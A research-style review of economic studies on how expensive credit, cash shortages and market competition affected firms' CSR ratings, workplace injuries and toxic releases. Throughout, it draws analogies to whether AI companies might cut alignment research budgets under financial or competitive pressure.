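Donations fell in a recession that also reduced sales, profits and confidence, so the totals can't show how much of the fall was due to expensive credit. Flammer and Ioannou isolated the effect of expensive credit by comparing 288 firms whose large loans came due in the six months after the credit panic of August 2007 with 382 firms whose loans came due in the six months before it. In 2006, the two groups were similar in size, profitability, debt and cash holdings.

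For the firms that refinanced after the panic, the cost of borrowing rose from 5.8% to 9.8%. They were replacing $512 million of debt on average, so the increase cost them about $20 million a year, or roughly 6% of their average annual profits during the crisis. This was a serious expense, but it would not threaten the survival of a typical firm in the group.

Flammer and Ioannou measured how much more each kind of investment changed at these firms between 2007 and 2009 than at firms that had refinanced earlier:

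| | Extra change at firms refinancing after the panic | Standard error | Average before the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | −2.3% | 0.9 | – |
| Capital spending, as % of plant and equipment | −2.1 points | 1.0 | 23.7% |
| R&D, as % of assets | +0.1 points | 0.1 | 4.2% |
| KLD strengths | −0.013 | 0.063 | 1.72 |

Firms facing expensive credit cut their workforce and their capital spending. Capital spending fell by 2.1 points, which means they spent about 9% less on buildings and equipment than they otherwise would have. Their R&D spending and responsibility ratings barely changed. Firms that had to replace especially large loans followed a similar pattern. The extra interest took about 18% of their profits and they cut 3.6% of their employees, but their responsibility ratings did not fall measurably.

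The result for ratings is less precise than it first appears. The standard error gives a range of values that are reasonably compatible with the data, known as the 95% confidence interval:

−0.013 ± 1.96 × 0.063 = −0.136 to +0.110

Relative to the average score of 1.72, this range runs from an 8% fall to a 6% rise. The study therefore rules out a collapse in CSR, but not a percentage cut as large as the 2.3% cut in the workforce. Flammer and Ioannou describe the effect as a well-estimated zero, partly because the cuts to staff and capital spending still appear when they use only the 221 firms with complete data. This shows that the smaller sample is large enough to detect changes in staffing, but it doesn't make the CSR estimate more precise, and the CSR range is slightly wider in that sample.

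Their stronger evidence comes from comparing investments within each firm. The number of KLD strengths rose relative to both the number of employees and capital spending, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. Firms therefore protected their programmes more than their jobs. But the ratings count programmes, so a firm that cut staff from every programme and closed none would still show this pattern.

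A company can also lay people off without losing its reputation for responsibility. Flammer and Ioannou give the example of Airbnb, which dismissed about 1,900 of its 7,500 employees during the COVID-19 pandemic. It won praise for letting them keep their laptops, continuing their health insurance for a year, and helping them find new jobs. An AI company might similarly lay off alignment researchers in a way that the public approves of.

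### The exception for firms that sell to other businesses

The average conceals a difference between business-to-consumer (B2C) firms, which sell mainly to the public, and business-to-business (B2B) firms, which sell mainly to other organisations. Among B2C firms, refinancing after the panic was associated with a rise of 0.043 KLD strengths, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect at B2B firms was lower by 0.164, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time (p = 0.034). The net effect for B2B firms is the sum of the two:

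0.043 − 0.164 = −0.121

That is about 7% of the average score, equivalent to one firm in eight losing a single strength. The p-value applies to the gap between the two kinds of firm, and Flammer and Ioannou don't report one for the fall at B2B firms alone. If the estimates for the two groups are roughly independent, the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.04 for the fall, small enough to distinguish it from zero.

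The proposed explanation is that CSR brings in less business for B2B firms than for firms that sell to consumers. A shopper may choose a brand partly because of how the company behaves, while a purchasing department follows formal procedures and compares cost with value. CSR programmes at B2B firms therefore earn a lower return, and more of them stop being worthwhile when borrowing becomes more expensive. R&D followed the same pattern. Firms in industries that do little R&D cut it when their credit became expensive, while firms in other industries kept it up.

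Flammer and Ioannou tested two other explanations. The first is that firms put off investments they can easily delay, and CSR and R&D are harder to delay than a new factory. Waiting is most valuable when the future is uncertain, so if this were the reason, firms with very volatile share prices would have responded differently from the rest, but they did not. The second is that CSR and R&D are slow to change, whatever their value. Firms in industries that do little R&D still cut it more after the researchers took account of how long products take to develop, how much each firm's R&D usually fluctuates and what kind of patents it holds. For CSR, their only evidence against this explanation is that B2B firms made cuts, which shows that such programmes can be cut within two years.

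The case for a strategic motive in CSR therefore depends heavily on one comparison between two broad groups, B2B and B2C industries, which differ in many other ways. A maker of industrial machinery might lose more of its sales in a recession than a supermarket, and so have less money for programmes of any kind. Public attention, rather than customers, could also explain the result, since journalists and politicians watch household brands more closely than component suppliers.

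The B2B exception gives some reason to worry about alignment budgets at AI companies, many of which earn much of their revenue from other businesses, but the comparison is only partly valid. A purchasing department has little reason to care whether a steel supplier funds a local school, but it has a direct interest in whether an AI system follows instructions and keeps data confidential. The B2B result is therefore a better guide to spending on alignment research that these customers can't use.

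Firms that kept their R&D and CSR while cutting staff and capital spending did better afterwards. In 2010–2011 their return on assets (yearly operating profit as a percentage of everything the firm owns) was 2.8 percentage points higher than at firms that had cut all four. Flammer and Ioannou warn that this strategy may not have caused the difference. A company with good prospects can afford to keep its programmes and would probably recover faster anyway. The comparison also involves only 204 firms. Harrison and Berman (2016), in *Corporate Social Performance and Economic Cycles*, found instead that companies with more KLD strengths had slightly lower profits the following year, whatever the state of the economy. They suggest that programmes cost money immediately and pay off later, if at all.

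### Short-term and long-term programmes

*Managing Responsibly in Tough Economic Times* (Bansal, Jiang and Jung, 2015) found that CSR did fall during the recession. It followed 1,666 US companies from 2003 to 2009 and divided their activities into two kinds. Tactical CSR, such as a one-off donation to a hunger charity, needs little time and few resources and is easy to stop. Strategic CSR, such as redesigning a supply chain to reduce its environmental damage, takes years, uses a lot of resources and changes how the company is organised. Companies cut back on both kinds in 2008–2009, but they cut strategic CSR less.

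Bansal and colleagues argue that strategic CSR lasts because it becomes part of a company's routines. Ending it means changing contracts, procedures and job descriptions, which is expensive, whereas a company can end a donation by not renewing it. Good financial results also helped offset the recession's effect, and protected strategic CSR more than tactical CSR. Some of the stronger firms even expanded their strategic programmes, according to *The Subtleties of CSR in Hard Times* in strategy+business.

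The same article says that Intel pledged $100 million to education programmes around the world shortly before reporting its results for the last quarter of 2008, a year in which its net income fell by 90%. The pledge doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it was large but Intel could have ended it without redesigning anything. It also shows that net income is a poor measure of what a company can afford, since a very large firm can have plenty of cash in a year when its profits nearly disappear.

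Strategic CSR may survive downturns because it is closely tied to daily operations, not because of its long time horizon. That would reconcile the finding that long-term programmes survive with the prediction that firms short of cash first cut the work with the most distant payoff. Alignment research can have a long horizon without being tied to operations. A safety test that every model must pass before release is part of a company's routine, and removing it would mean rewriting the release process. A team studying how to supervise much more capable future systems has an equally long horizon, but if no product depends on its work, a company could close it as easily as it ends a donation.

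### Which areas suffer

Harrison and Berman looked at a longer period and at each area of CSR separately. They compared the KLD marks of 837 US companies from 1995 to 2009 with the previous year's growth in output per person. They used the same 50 marks throughout so that changes in KLD's list could not affect the result, and they controlled for each company's size, cash, debt and profitability.

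| Area | Strengths when growth is slow | Concerns when growth is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Community | No clear change | Rise |
| Diversity | Rise | No clear change |
| Employee relations | No clear change | Rise |
| Environment | Rise | Rise |
| Product quality and safety | Rise slightly | Rise |

The concerns are easier to explain because they include layoffs, underfunded pensions, tax disputes and breaches of safety rules, all of which can result from trying to save money. In 2008, for example, the drug developer Cytokinetics received an employee concern for cutting its workforce by 29%. Harrison and Berman found that employee concerns increased the most.

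They had not expected strengths to increase as well. One explanation they offer is that new factories and markets look risky in a recession, which makes CSR relatively appealing. Another is that a company can stand out by improving its reputation while its rivals are cutting back. The increase was largest in diversity, where companies could earn many of the marks at little cost, for instance by appointing a woman or a member of a minority to the board, or by adopting a policy that supports gay and lesbian employees. Strengths in the community category, which mostly reflect charitable giving, did not increase. In their summary of the study, they also say that employee programmes grew in slow periods, but the estimate is too small to distinguish from zero.

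If these results are right, companies respond to hard times by adding inexpensive programmes that people will notice and neglecting things that cost money to maintain. A net score would then be particularly misleading, because a company that gained a point for a new policy and lost one for a safety violation would appear unchanged.

But the results could also come from an upward drift in the marks that was unrelated to economic growth. Every company experiences the same national growth rate in a given year, so the 837 companies provide only 15 different years to compare. Hong and colleagues found that both strengths and concerns rose over roughly the same period. Growth was fast in the late 1990s and slow in 2001 and 2008, so marks that were drifting upwards anyway would appear to rise in response to slower growth. Harrison and Berman's method allows for random differences between years but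 would not fully remove such a drift. The differences between areas are somewhat more reliable, though marks may also have drifted faster in some areas than in others.

### How the findings fit together

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Flammer and Ioannou estimated the extra effect of expensive credit on firms that were all going through the same recession. Bansal and colleagues compared companies before and during the recession, so their estimate also includes the effects of lost sales, general anxiety and anything else that changed in 2008 and 2009. That makes it less certain that the recession was the cause.

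Another reason is that a programme can survive on a smaller budget. Suppose two companies each run four programmes costing $1 million apiece. The recession leads both to cut every programme by 10%, so each now spends $3.6 million. One then has to refinance at crisis rates and cuts its total to $3.4 million. Both still run all four programmes, so both keep four KLD strengths. A study of ratings would therefore find that expensive credit had no effect, while a study with spending data would find that it reduced spending by $200,000. Neither study would count the $400,000 that each company had already cut because of the recession, since both measure only the difference between the two companies.

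US companies probably spent less on CSR during the crisis, mainly by giving less and trimming budgets, and closed relatively few established programmes. There is strong evidence that donations fell in 2009, but only indirect evidence that other CSR budgets shrank. Expensive credit seems to have been a minor cause of the cuts at companies that sell to the public, and a somewhat larger one at those that sell to other businesses.

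The crisis is a limited guide to what would happen at a young AI company that ran out of money. The firms in Flammer and Ioannou's study were established borrowers, and those that refinanced after the panic still earned an average of $336 million a year during the crisis. Flammer and Ioannou caution that their results may not apply to small, newly listed companies without access to large bank loans. A profitable firm can absorb an extra $20 million in interest by buying less equipment, but a company that depends on investors to cover its losses would face a much larger shortfall if a funding round failed. Its equipment would also include the chips used for alignment experiments, so cuts to capital spending could leave its alignment researchers with less compute even if it kept all of them.

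## Workplace injuries and pollution when firms are short of cash

Responsibility ratings held steady in the credit crunch of 2007–2009, but they count programmes, and a company can cut its maintenance budget without ending any of them. Injuries and toxic releases are better evidence of such cuts because they depend on choices outsiders rarely see, such as whether a firm replaces worn parts, trains new staff properly or buys cleaner equipment.

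### Why precautions are easy to cut

Many safety precautions are mundane. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, give the example of replacing steel hoisting cable with synthetic cable, which costs more but recoils less if it snaps. The aluminium company Alcoa limited forklifts to four miles per hour on one production floor. Such rules also cost money because they slow work down and someone has to enforce them. After three fatal accidents at one plant between 1971 and 1988, Alcoa spent $4 million on safety improvements there in one year.

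An example with invented numbers shows why a firm short of cash might skip a precaution that is worth buying. Suppose a machine guard costs $100,000 and lasts five years. It lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident from 6% to 2%, and an accident costs the company $1 million in lost production and legal claims. On average, the guard saves the company $40,000 a year, or $200,000 over its life. But in the first year the company pays $100,000 and saves an average of only $40,000. If it has a loan to repay that year, it may skip the guard because most of the savings would come too late to help with the repayment.

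Outsiders would struggle to notice that the company had skipped the guard, because it would still have a 94% chance of getting through the year without an accident, against 98% with the guard. Suppose an outsider first thinks there is a 50% chance that the company skipped it. A year without an accident should lower that estimate only to 49%, and five such years only to 45%. An accident would raise it to 75%, but only after the harm had happened.

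Managers have a similar problem. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, and serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to show investors the benefit of preventing them. A missed loan payment, by contrast, brings an immediate complaint from the lender. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that firms with cash-flow problems often pay their debts at the expense of "softer claims", whose value is harder to measure or takes years to appear.

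Accidents sometimes reveal spending cuts. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the explosion on a decision not to replace a worn valve, which was made under pressure to cut costs.

### Injuries, debt and cash

US law requires many employers to keep a log of injuries that need more than first aid. Cohn and Wardlaw used logs collected by the Bureau of Labor Statistics from 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 listed companies between 2002 and 2009. The average workplace had about 4 injuries a year per 100 employees, and slightly under a third of these injuries kept someone off work for at least a day.

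When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. In a workforce of 1,000, that is about two injuries on top of the usual 41. Injuries that kept people off work rose by 6.5%. These estimates compare each workplace with itself in other years, after removing changes common to its industry or state. They are larger than earlier estimates of how much injuries fall after a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

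Debt might not be the cause. For example, a company could borrow to expand quickly and then have more accidents because many of its workers are new. Cohn and Wardlaw don't treat the result as strong evidence of cause and effect. They also found that workplaces whose parent companies had more cash were safer, but this link disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time.

They therefore turned to three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

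- The 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad gave cash to companies with foreign profits.
- The credit panic of August 2007 took cash from companies with a lot of debt due in the following year.
- The price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s in 2009. Oil producers had more cash when the price was high, including for their workplaces that had nothing to do with oil.

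For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw used difference-in-differences, matching affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Change in injury rate | Implied change for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax break | 949 | About −2% | 8.7% fewer injuries with more cash |
| Credit crunch | 575 | About +3% | 11.9% more injuries with less cash |
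| Oil price | 150 | About −2% for each doubling of the price | 8.4% fewer injuries with more cash |

The last column is the least certain, because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each event gave or took away. For the credit crunch, they assumed that companies could not refinance any of the debt that came due. Their published coefficient also implies a figure closer to 9% than to 11.9%.

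The credit crunch test is the weakest of the three. Consumer industries accounted for 59% of the affected workplaces but only 21% of the matched group, and the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis. The result mostly survived when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces on one characteristic at a time, including their earlier injury trend. The oil test has more comparable groups, but its affected workplaces belong to only 19 companies. The case for a cash effect depends on the three tests agreeing, since a flaw in one is unlikely to affect the others in the same way. The evidence is weaker for injuries that kept people off work, because these were less common.

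After the tax break, injuries fell more at companies with more debt, but Rusinova and Wernicke found that the same tax break lowered the rated CSR strengths of the most financially constrained firms. These results could both be explained if firms short of cash keep up visible programmes to reassure lenders while spending less on maintenance, and do the reverse when money arrives. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different firms and different measures of constraint.

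Cutting safety may not save money in the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate in the previous year was one standard deviation higher. They estimated that each injury costs the company about $99,000, but warn that this figure depends on many assumptions. If it is roughly right, a manager who cared only about long-term profit would want many of the precautions that firms short of cash give up.

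*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety got worse at companies after they broke a condition of their loans. Breaking a condition gives the lender more control over how the company is run, and the study attributes the decline in safety to the cost-cutting that lenders demanded.

More business can also make work more dangerous. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines, where the value of ore can jump with world prices. Injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially when prices rose. They favour the explanation that stopping work for a repair or a training session costs more when each hour of production earns more. Injuries fell, however, when an event gave mines more cash without making production more valuable. That fall supports Cohn and Wardlaw's account of cash, but the price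 results show that a boom can still reduce safety overall.

### Airlines, where failure is public

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Nancy Rose, 1990) found that airlines with lower operating margins (profit as a share of sales) were more likely to have serious accidents, according to Cohn and Wardlaw's summary. This was so even though airlines should have an unusually strong reputational motive to protect safety spending, since plane crashes are widely publicised.

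Later research supports part of this. In 1997, Georges Dionne and colleagues reported the same link with profit margins, but found some evidence that debt mattered only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios reported in 2013 that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. Late flights are common enough to measure well, but they don't show that an airline has cut back on maintenance.

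The link between profits and crashes is plausible but not firmly established, because there are few airlines and few serious accidents to study, and bad management could cause both low profits and accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw's tests deal better with the management problem, although they concern injuries to workers, not passengers. If Rose is right, the publicity that follows a crash does not fully protect safety spending. Passengers still can't compare two airlines' maintenance before buying a ticket.

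### Toxic releases when money is cheaper

Large US factories must report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Xu and Kim (2022) used this inventory in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* to study whether companies pollute more when short of money. They measured financial constraints partly by analysing the language in companies' public filings. In their data for 1990–2014, about 65% of toxic waste went directly into the environment, and companies treated, recovered or recycled the rest.

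Xu and Kim found that financially constrained companies released more toxic chemicals. They also studied three events that probably changed companies' access to money for reasons unrelated to pollution, and found that releases fell when money became easier to obtain. Xu and Kim point out that pollution control uses a lot of energy, labour and materials, which makes it an obvious place to save.

*Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility* (Goetz, 2018) examines one such event. In September 2011, the US Federal Reserve announced that it would buy $400 billion of long-term government bonds and sell short-term ones, and it later expanded the program by $267 billion. With fewer long-term government bonds on the market, investors had more reason to buy long-term bonds from companies. Companies that relied on long-term debt should therefore have gained the most.

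Goetz followed 9,978 plants from 2006 to 2016. After the programme began, toxic releases fell more at plants whose parent companies relied more on long-term debt, but the difference was small. Each standard deviation of additional reliance went with an extra fall of about 1% of a standard deviation in releases. The effect on pollution control was more noticeable. In an average year, plants reported a new measure to reduce emissions for about 3% of the chemicals they released, and a one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on long-term debt raised that share by 1.2 percentage points, or about 40%.

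Plants report their own releases, so the reported drop might reflect better form-filling rather than less pollution. Goetz checked this with government air monitors and found that pollution also fell more around the affected plants. It is less certain that the programme made borrowing much cheaper, since some of the research he cites found little effect on corporate bond rates overall. *Bank Liquidity, Credit Supply, and the Environment* (Levine, Lin and colleagues, 2018) studied a different source of cheap credit. Shale gas discoveries brought large deposits to some banks, which could then lend more in counties without shale. Goetz cites the paper as evidence that this lending reduced pollution.

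### How regulation and liability limit the cuts

A company that has already broken the rules has a stronger reason to spend its extra money on pollution control, because another violation could be expensive. Goetz found that the increase in pollution control came mainly from plants that had faced an EPA or state enforcement action in the previous five years. At plants with no such record, cheaper debt made no measurable difference. Within companies, too, the spending went to the plants at greatest legal risk. In *Financing Conditions and Toxic Emissions*, Goetz (2019) again found a stronger effect at firms that were breaking environmental rules.

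Xu and Kim describe companies as weighing the cost of pollution control against the legal liability they might face without it. They found that financial constraints increased toxic releases more when regulators enforced the rules less strictly and when outsiders monitored companies less closely.

Lenders' liability can also affect how much a company pollutes. A 1996 law reduced the risk that a US lender would become responsible for cleaning up polluted land that a borrower had pledged as security. Bellon's *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* found that companies whose lenders benefited from the law then polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, while their production and employment changed little. Lenders that still faced the risk offered worse loan terms, which gave borrowers a reason to pollute less. Lenders generally don't pay for a borrower's workplace injuries,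 so they have less reason to object when the borrower cuts back on safety.

Regulators inspect few worksites, which limits how well they can enforce safety rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration and its state partners inspected less than 1.2% of US worksites in 2012, according to Cohn and Wardlaw. At that rate, an average worksite would wait more than 80 years for an inspection, although inspectors don't choose sites at random.

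Firms may also cut precautions that the rules don't cover. A 2003 study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. That seems to contradict Cohn and Wardlaw's result, but they suggest that firms short of money can cut safety in ways that raise injuries without breaking a rule. The earlier study was also small and did not compare each company with itself over time. If Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation is right, passing an inspection is poor evidence that a company has kept up the rest of its safety spending.

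### Spending with no inspector and little liability

Alignment research, especially on future systems, is also a precaution that a company can cut without outsiders noticing. Xu and Kim's results imply that companies short of money would make larger cuts to spending that the law does not require, because cutting it carries fewer legal risks. Goetz's results imply that extra money would do little to increase such spending, because companies used cheap debt mainly where regulators had already caught them. If both are right, an AI company might cut alignment research when money is short and not restore it when money returns, unless its leaders value the work for other reasons. Some probably do, and neither study measured that kind of commitment.

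AI companies also get less warning than factories when they cut safety spending too much. A factory that neglects training may see injuries rise within a year, and it bears part of the cost through lost production and higher wages for dangerous work. An AI company that neglects research on future systems may see no consequences for years, and much of the harm could fall on people outside the company. Legal liability would discourage such neglect only if the company could pay for the damage, and a company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose in a lawsuit.

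Employees are a possible safeguard because they can see problems that investors may miss, but their knowledge alone is not enough. Factory workers can see many hazards, such as a missing machine guard, yet injuries still rose at companies short of cash. Alignment researchers also know when they have lost staff or compute, and those who can easily find another job may be more willing to complain than factory workers who can't.

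The size of the injury effect can't be used to estimate how much alignment budgets would change. A 9% rise in injuries could follow a small cut in an important precaution or a large cut in a wasteful one, and Cohn and Wardlaw had no spending data to distinguish the two. They could detect the effect only because the law required thousands of workplaces to keep similar records. There are too few leading AI companies for a comparable test, even if they all published their spending.

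In the mining study, mines became more dangerous when the price of metal rose. An AI company whose sales are growing quickly could similarly cut its alignment research even if it has plenty of cash. The chips that run alignment experiments could instead serve paying customers or train the next model, and a safety test that delays a release loses the company more revenue when demand is high.

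## US tariff cuts, 1992–2005: more competition and responsibility ratings

When a cheaper rival starts taking its customers, a company may cut its responsibility spending even if it has plenty of cash, or it may spend more on whatever makes customers and staff prefer it to the rival. Flammer's *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015) found that when the United States cut import tariffs (taxes on foreign goods) in the 1990s, the manufacturers that faced more foreign competition improved their responsibility ratings. But studies of Chinese factories and New York garages found that competition made conduct worse.

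### Cheaper rivals and choosy customers

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition can spread conduct that people usually blame on greed. He assumes that business owners value ethical conduct but spend less on it when their income falls, as they do on most things. A firm that cuts its costs by behaving unethically can lower its price. Its rivals must then lower theirs, so their owners earn less and become less willing to pay for ethical conduct.

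Child labour is one of his examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workshop sells 1,000 pairs of shoes a year at $20 a pair. Each pair costs $17 to make with adult workers and $15 with children. The owner earns $3,000 a year by hiring adults and could earn $5,000 by hiring children, so hiring adults costs 40% of the possible income. If a rival hires children and pushes the price down to $18, the owner can earn $1,000 with adults or $3,000 with children, so hiring adults costs 67% of the possible income. At $16, the workshop would lose $1,000 a year unless it hired children.

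Shleifer applies similar reasoning to bribery, executive pay, misleading accounts and the commercial ventures of universities. In the accounting example, companies compete for investors. Shleifer suggests that without creative accounting, some young companies that funded themselves by selling shares during the dot-com boom might have found capital too expensive to survive. An AI company that depends on investors could face similar pressure even if its customers were loyal.

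He doubts that shoppers will solve the problem, because most want cheap shoes and don't care who made them. Protests may work on Nike, whose famous name brings in extra profit, but not on a subcontractor with no profit to spare. But in the long run he expects competition to improve ethics, because it makes societies richer, and people with more money will pay more for good behaviour.

The strategic view of CSR is that enough customers care about responsible conduct that a firm can use it to stand out from cheaper rivals. In *Abstinence from Child Labor and Profit Seeking*, Davies considers two firms whose customers differ in how much they value goods made without child labour. Both firms earn more if only one uses child labour.

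Suppose a pair of shoes costs $10 to make with child labour and $12 without, and buyers would pay anywhere from nothing to $4 extra for adult-made shoes, spread evenly across that range. If both firms use child labour, they undercut each other until the price reaches $10 and neither makes a profit. If one switches to adult labour, its most profitable price is $14 and its rival's is $12. Each firm then sells to half the buyers and makes a profit of $2 a pair.

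The extra profit disappears if buyers can't tell which shoes were made by adults, because nobody will pay more for a claim that any firm could make. It also disappears if a ban forces both firms to hire adults, since they then sell the same product again. Davies offers the model to explain why firms that avoid child labour don't support bans on competitors' imports.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, also dispute the idea that competition erodes morals. In their theoretical analysis, intense competition doesn't weaken the ethics of suppliers who judge actions by their consequences. The exceptions are non-profits and highly ethical suppliers, whose standards competition may lower. An AI company that aims to be unusually careful could be one of these exceptions.

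### Thirty-four tariff cuts

Comparing competitive industries with sheltered ones can't show how competition affects CSR. Chief executives who think long term may favour CSR and also choose to work in sheltered industries, and some companies may use CSR to keep rivals out. Flammer therefore looked for increases in competition that were outside companies' control.

She counted a tariff cut as large if it was at least three times the industry's average yearly change. KLD ratings begin in 1991, and she found 34 large cuts from 1992 onwards. Sixteen of them took place in 1995 and the last in 1998, although her tariff data run to 2005. The cuts affected makers of products including dolls, tyres, medicines and X-ray machines.

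On average, the tariff fell from 2.6% of a product's value to 1.3%, or by $1.30 on a $100 import. The cut was small, but Flammer points out that the 1989 free trade agreement between the United States and Canada, which economists commonly regard as a substantial increase in competition, lowered tariffs by only about one percentage point. For the cuts from 1997 onwards, she also searched companies' annual reports. Affected companies became 38% more likely to discuss growing competition, compared with 7% for similar companies without a tariff cut.

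Flammer matched each of 254 affected firms with an unaffected firm in the same broad industry that had a similar KLD score, size, profitability, market valuation, cash holdings and debt. She compared how much their average number of KLD strengths changed from the three years before the cut to the three years after.

Both groups gained strengths, but the affected firms gained 0.32 to 0.40 more, depending on the method. They started with an average of 1.75, so the extra gain was 18–23%. One of the main estimates, 0.363, has a standard error of 0.085, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.53, or 11–30% of the starting average. The gap between the groups was small in the first year and became clear after two years, which is a plausible time for a company to plan and start a programme.

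Larger tariff cuts had larger effects. The estimate was 0.25 strengths when Flammer included every cut at least twice the usual size, and 0.50 when she included only those at least four times the usual size. This pattern makes coincidence less likely and makes it harder to argue that the affected industries were simply different. The two groups' scores also moved similarly in the five years before the cuts, which further weakens that argument.

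Lobbying is another possible problem, since politicians may cut tariffs in industries that are already declining. The effect was 0.30 strengths for cuts made under large multilateral agreements, which are harder for a single industry to influence. Ratings might also have risen because companies publicised their existing programmes more. Flammer found almost the same effect after controlling for advertising budgets, though companies can also publicise programmes without advertising. A gain of a fifth in the ratings also doesn't mean that responsibility spending rose by a fifth.

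### Who gained from the new programmes

Flammer divided the KLD strengths by who benefits from them:

| Group | Extra strengths at affected firms | Standard error | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.173 | 0.047 | 47% |
| Customers | 0.134 | 0.054 | 37% |
| Environment | 0.057 | 0.027 | 16% |
| Society at large | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0% |

About 84% of the gain in ratings came from strengths that benefit employees and customers, whose decisions directly affect a company's costs and sales. If competition had made firms more generous in general, the strengths that benefit society at large should have increased too. The average rise in ratings is therefore poor evidence that competition protects spending on everyone else.

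Earlier research had found a similar division, according to a review in *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?* (Duanmu, Bu and Pittman, 2018). Declerck and M'Zali (2012) reported that competition was associated with more action for shareholders and employees but not for other groups. Fisman, Heal and Nair (2006) found no significant link between competition and corporate philanthropy.

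Alignment research on future systems mainly protects people who are neither customers nor staff, which puts it closest to the last row of the table. The employee ratings are a weaker match, even though AI companies compete to hire alignment researchers, because KLD's employee strengths cover things like flexible hours, share ownership and workplace safety. A company could try to keep its researchers by raising their pay instead of giving them more compute for their experiments, and this would fail only if enough of them cared more about the compute. Flammer also cautions that some employee programmes may have been a way to win staff support for other changes at the company.

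The gain was 0.56 strengths at B2C firms, about 32% of the average starting score, and 0.25 at B2B firms, about 14%. B2B firms later lost strengths when their credit became expensive in 2007–2009. A B2B company may respond to a new competitor by doing more for its customers and staff, as long as it can afford to.

Flammer attributes B2C firms' stronger response to consumers' greater interest in CSR, as she and Ioannou later did for the credit crunch, but she warns that this comparison is less certain than her main result. Foreign rivals may have had a bigger cost advantage in consumer goods, so B2C firms may have responded more because they faced a greater threat.

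### Competition laws and carbon emissions

Evidence from other countries also links competition to higher ratings. Ding, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared the CSR scores of 1,789 manufacturers in 48 countries between 2002 and 2015 with changes in those countries' laws against price-fixing, harmful mergers and the abuse of market power. When a country's laws became stricter by one standard deviation, its firms' scores rose by about 5 points, or 10% of the average score.

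The increase was about twice as large in countries where people cared more about issues such as the environment and workers' rights. It was more than twice as large at firms that had a lot of market power before the law changed, and smaller at firms that were financially constrained. The last two findings don't rule out Shleifer's argument. A firm with market power can lose some profit to competitors and still afford a new programme, unlike his workshop owner, who has nothing left to spend.

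A 2012 study by Ioannou and Serafeim, cited by Duanmu and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion, finding lower social performance in countries whose laws encourage competition. Ding and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries can't explain their result. Governments often pass several reforms at once, but Ding and colleagues' estimate barely changed when they accounted for financial development, the quality of institutions and economic freedom. A weakness is that their scores include some inexpensive items, such as having a CSR committee or publishing a CSR report.

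Carbon emissions measure conduct more directly than responsibility ratings do. Nerlinger, Kathan and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Competition Affect Firms' Carbon Performance?*, used US tariff cuts to study emission intensity, the carbon a firm emits relative to its revenue. They report in an article for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, that intensity fell by 20–25% for firms' own production and 10–15% for the energy they bought. They found no evidence that total emissions rose.

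Manufacturers facing cheaper imports have a reason to save money on fuel and electricity, so their emissions may fall even if they aren't concerned about the climate. Firms with low emission intensity tended to invest in deeper improvements, while those with high intensity were more likely to adopt environmental measures that outsiders could see.

Pursiainen, Sun and Xiang (2025), in *The Carbon Cost of Competitive Pressure*, found instead that firms facing more competition had higher emission intensity. They measured competition by "product fluidity", which is high when rivals change their products in ways that threaten the firm's own. The link was stronger in areas where people worried less about climate change. It was at least as strong at firms with long-term shareholders as at other firms, so impatient investors are probably not the main cause.

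These two results may differ because the firms faced different kinds of competition. Cheaper imports push a firm to save fuel, while rivals' new products may push it to spend its money and attention on development. This explanation is speculative, but competition among AI companies is more like the second kind, because they try to release better models before their rivals do.

### Chinese factories after 2001

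China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and cut its import tariffs sharply over the next few years. Duanmu and colleagues studied the effect on factories in Jiangsu, a wealthy province next to Shanghai, from 2000 to 2005. Industries with high tariffs in 1999 had the most protection to lose, so their factories faced the largest increase in competition.

A government programme rated each factory's environmental performance from 1 (black) to 5 (green), based on evidence such as inspections, pollution accidents and public complaints. Duanmu and colleagues calculated that a one-standard-deviation increase in competition lowered a factory's rating by about 0.76 points. The drop was larger at firms they classed as competing on cost, and smaller at firms that spent more on advertising than was typical for their industry.

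They give several reasons why Chinese firms did not respond as American ones had. Chinese consumers at the time cared mainly about price and how well a product worked, and had little reliable information about how much its manufacturer polluted. Counterfeits also made it harder to profit from a trusted brand. Low cost was the Chinese firms' main strength, while American manufacturers had little chance of matching foreign rivals on price and so had more reason to compete in other ways. This would suggest that the AI companies selling the cheapest models have the least reason to compete on safety.

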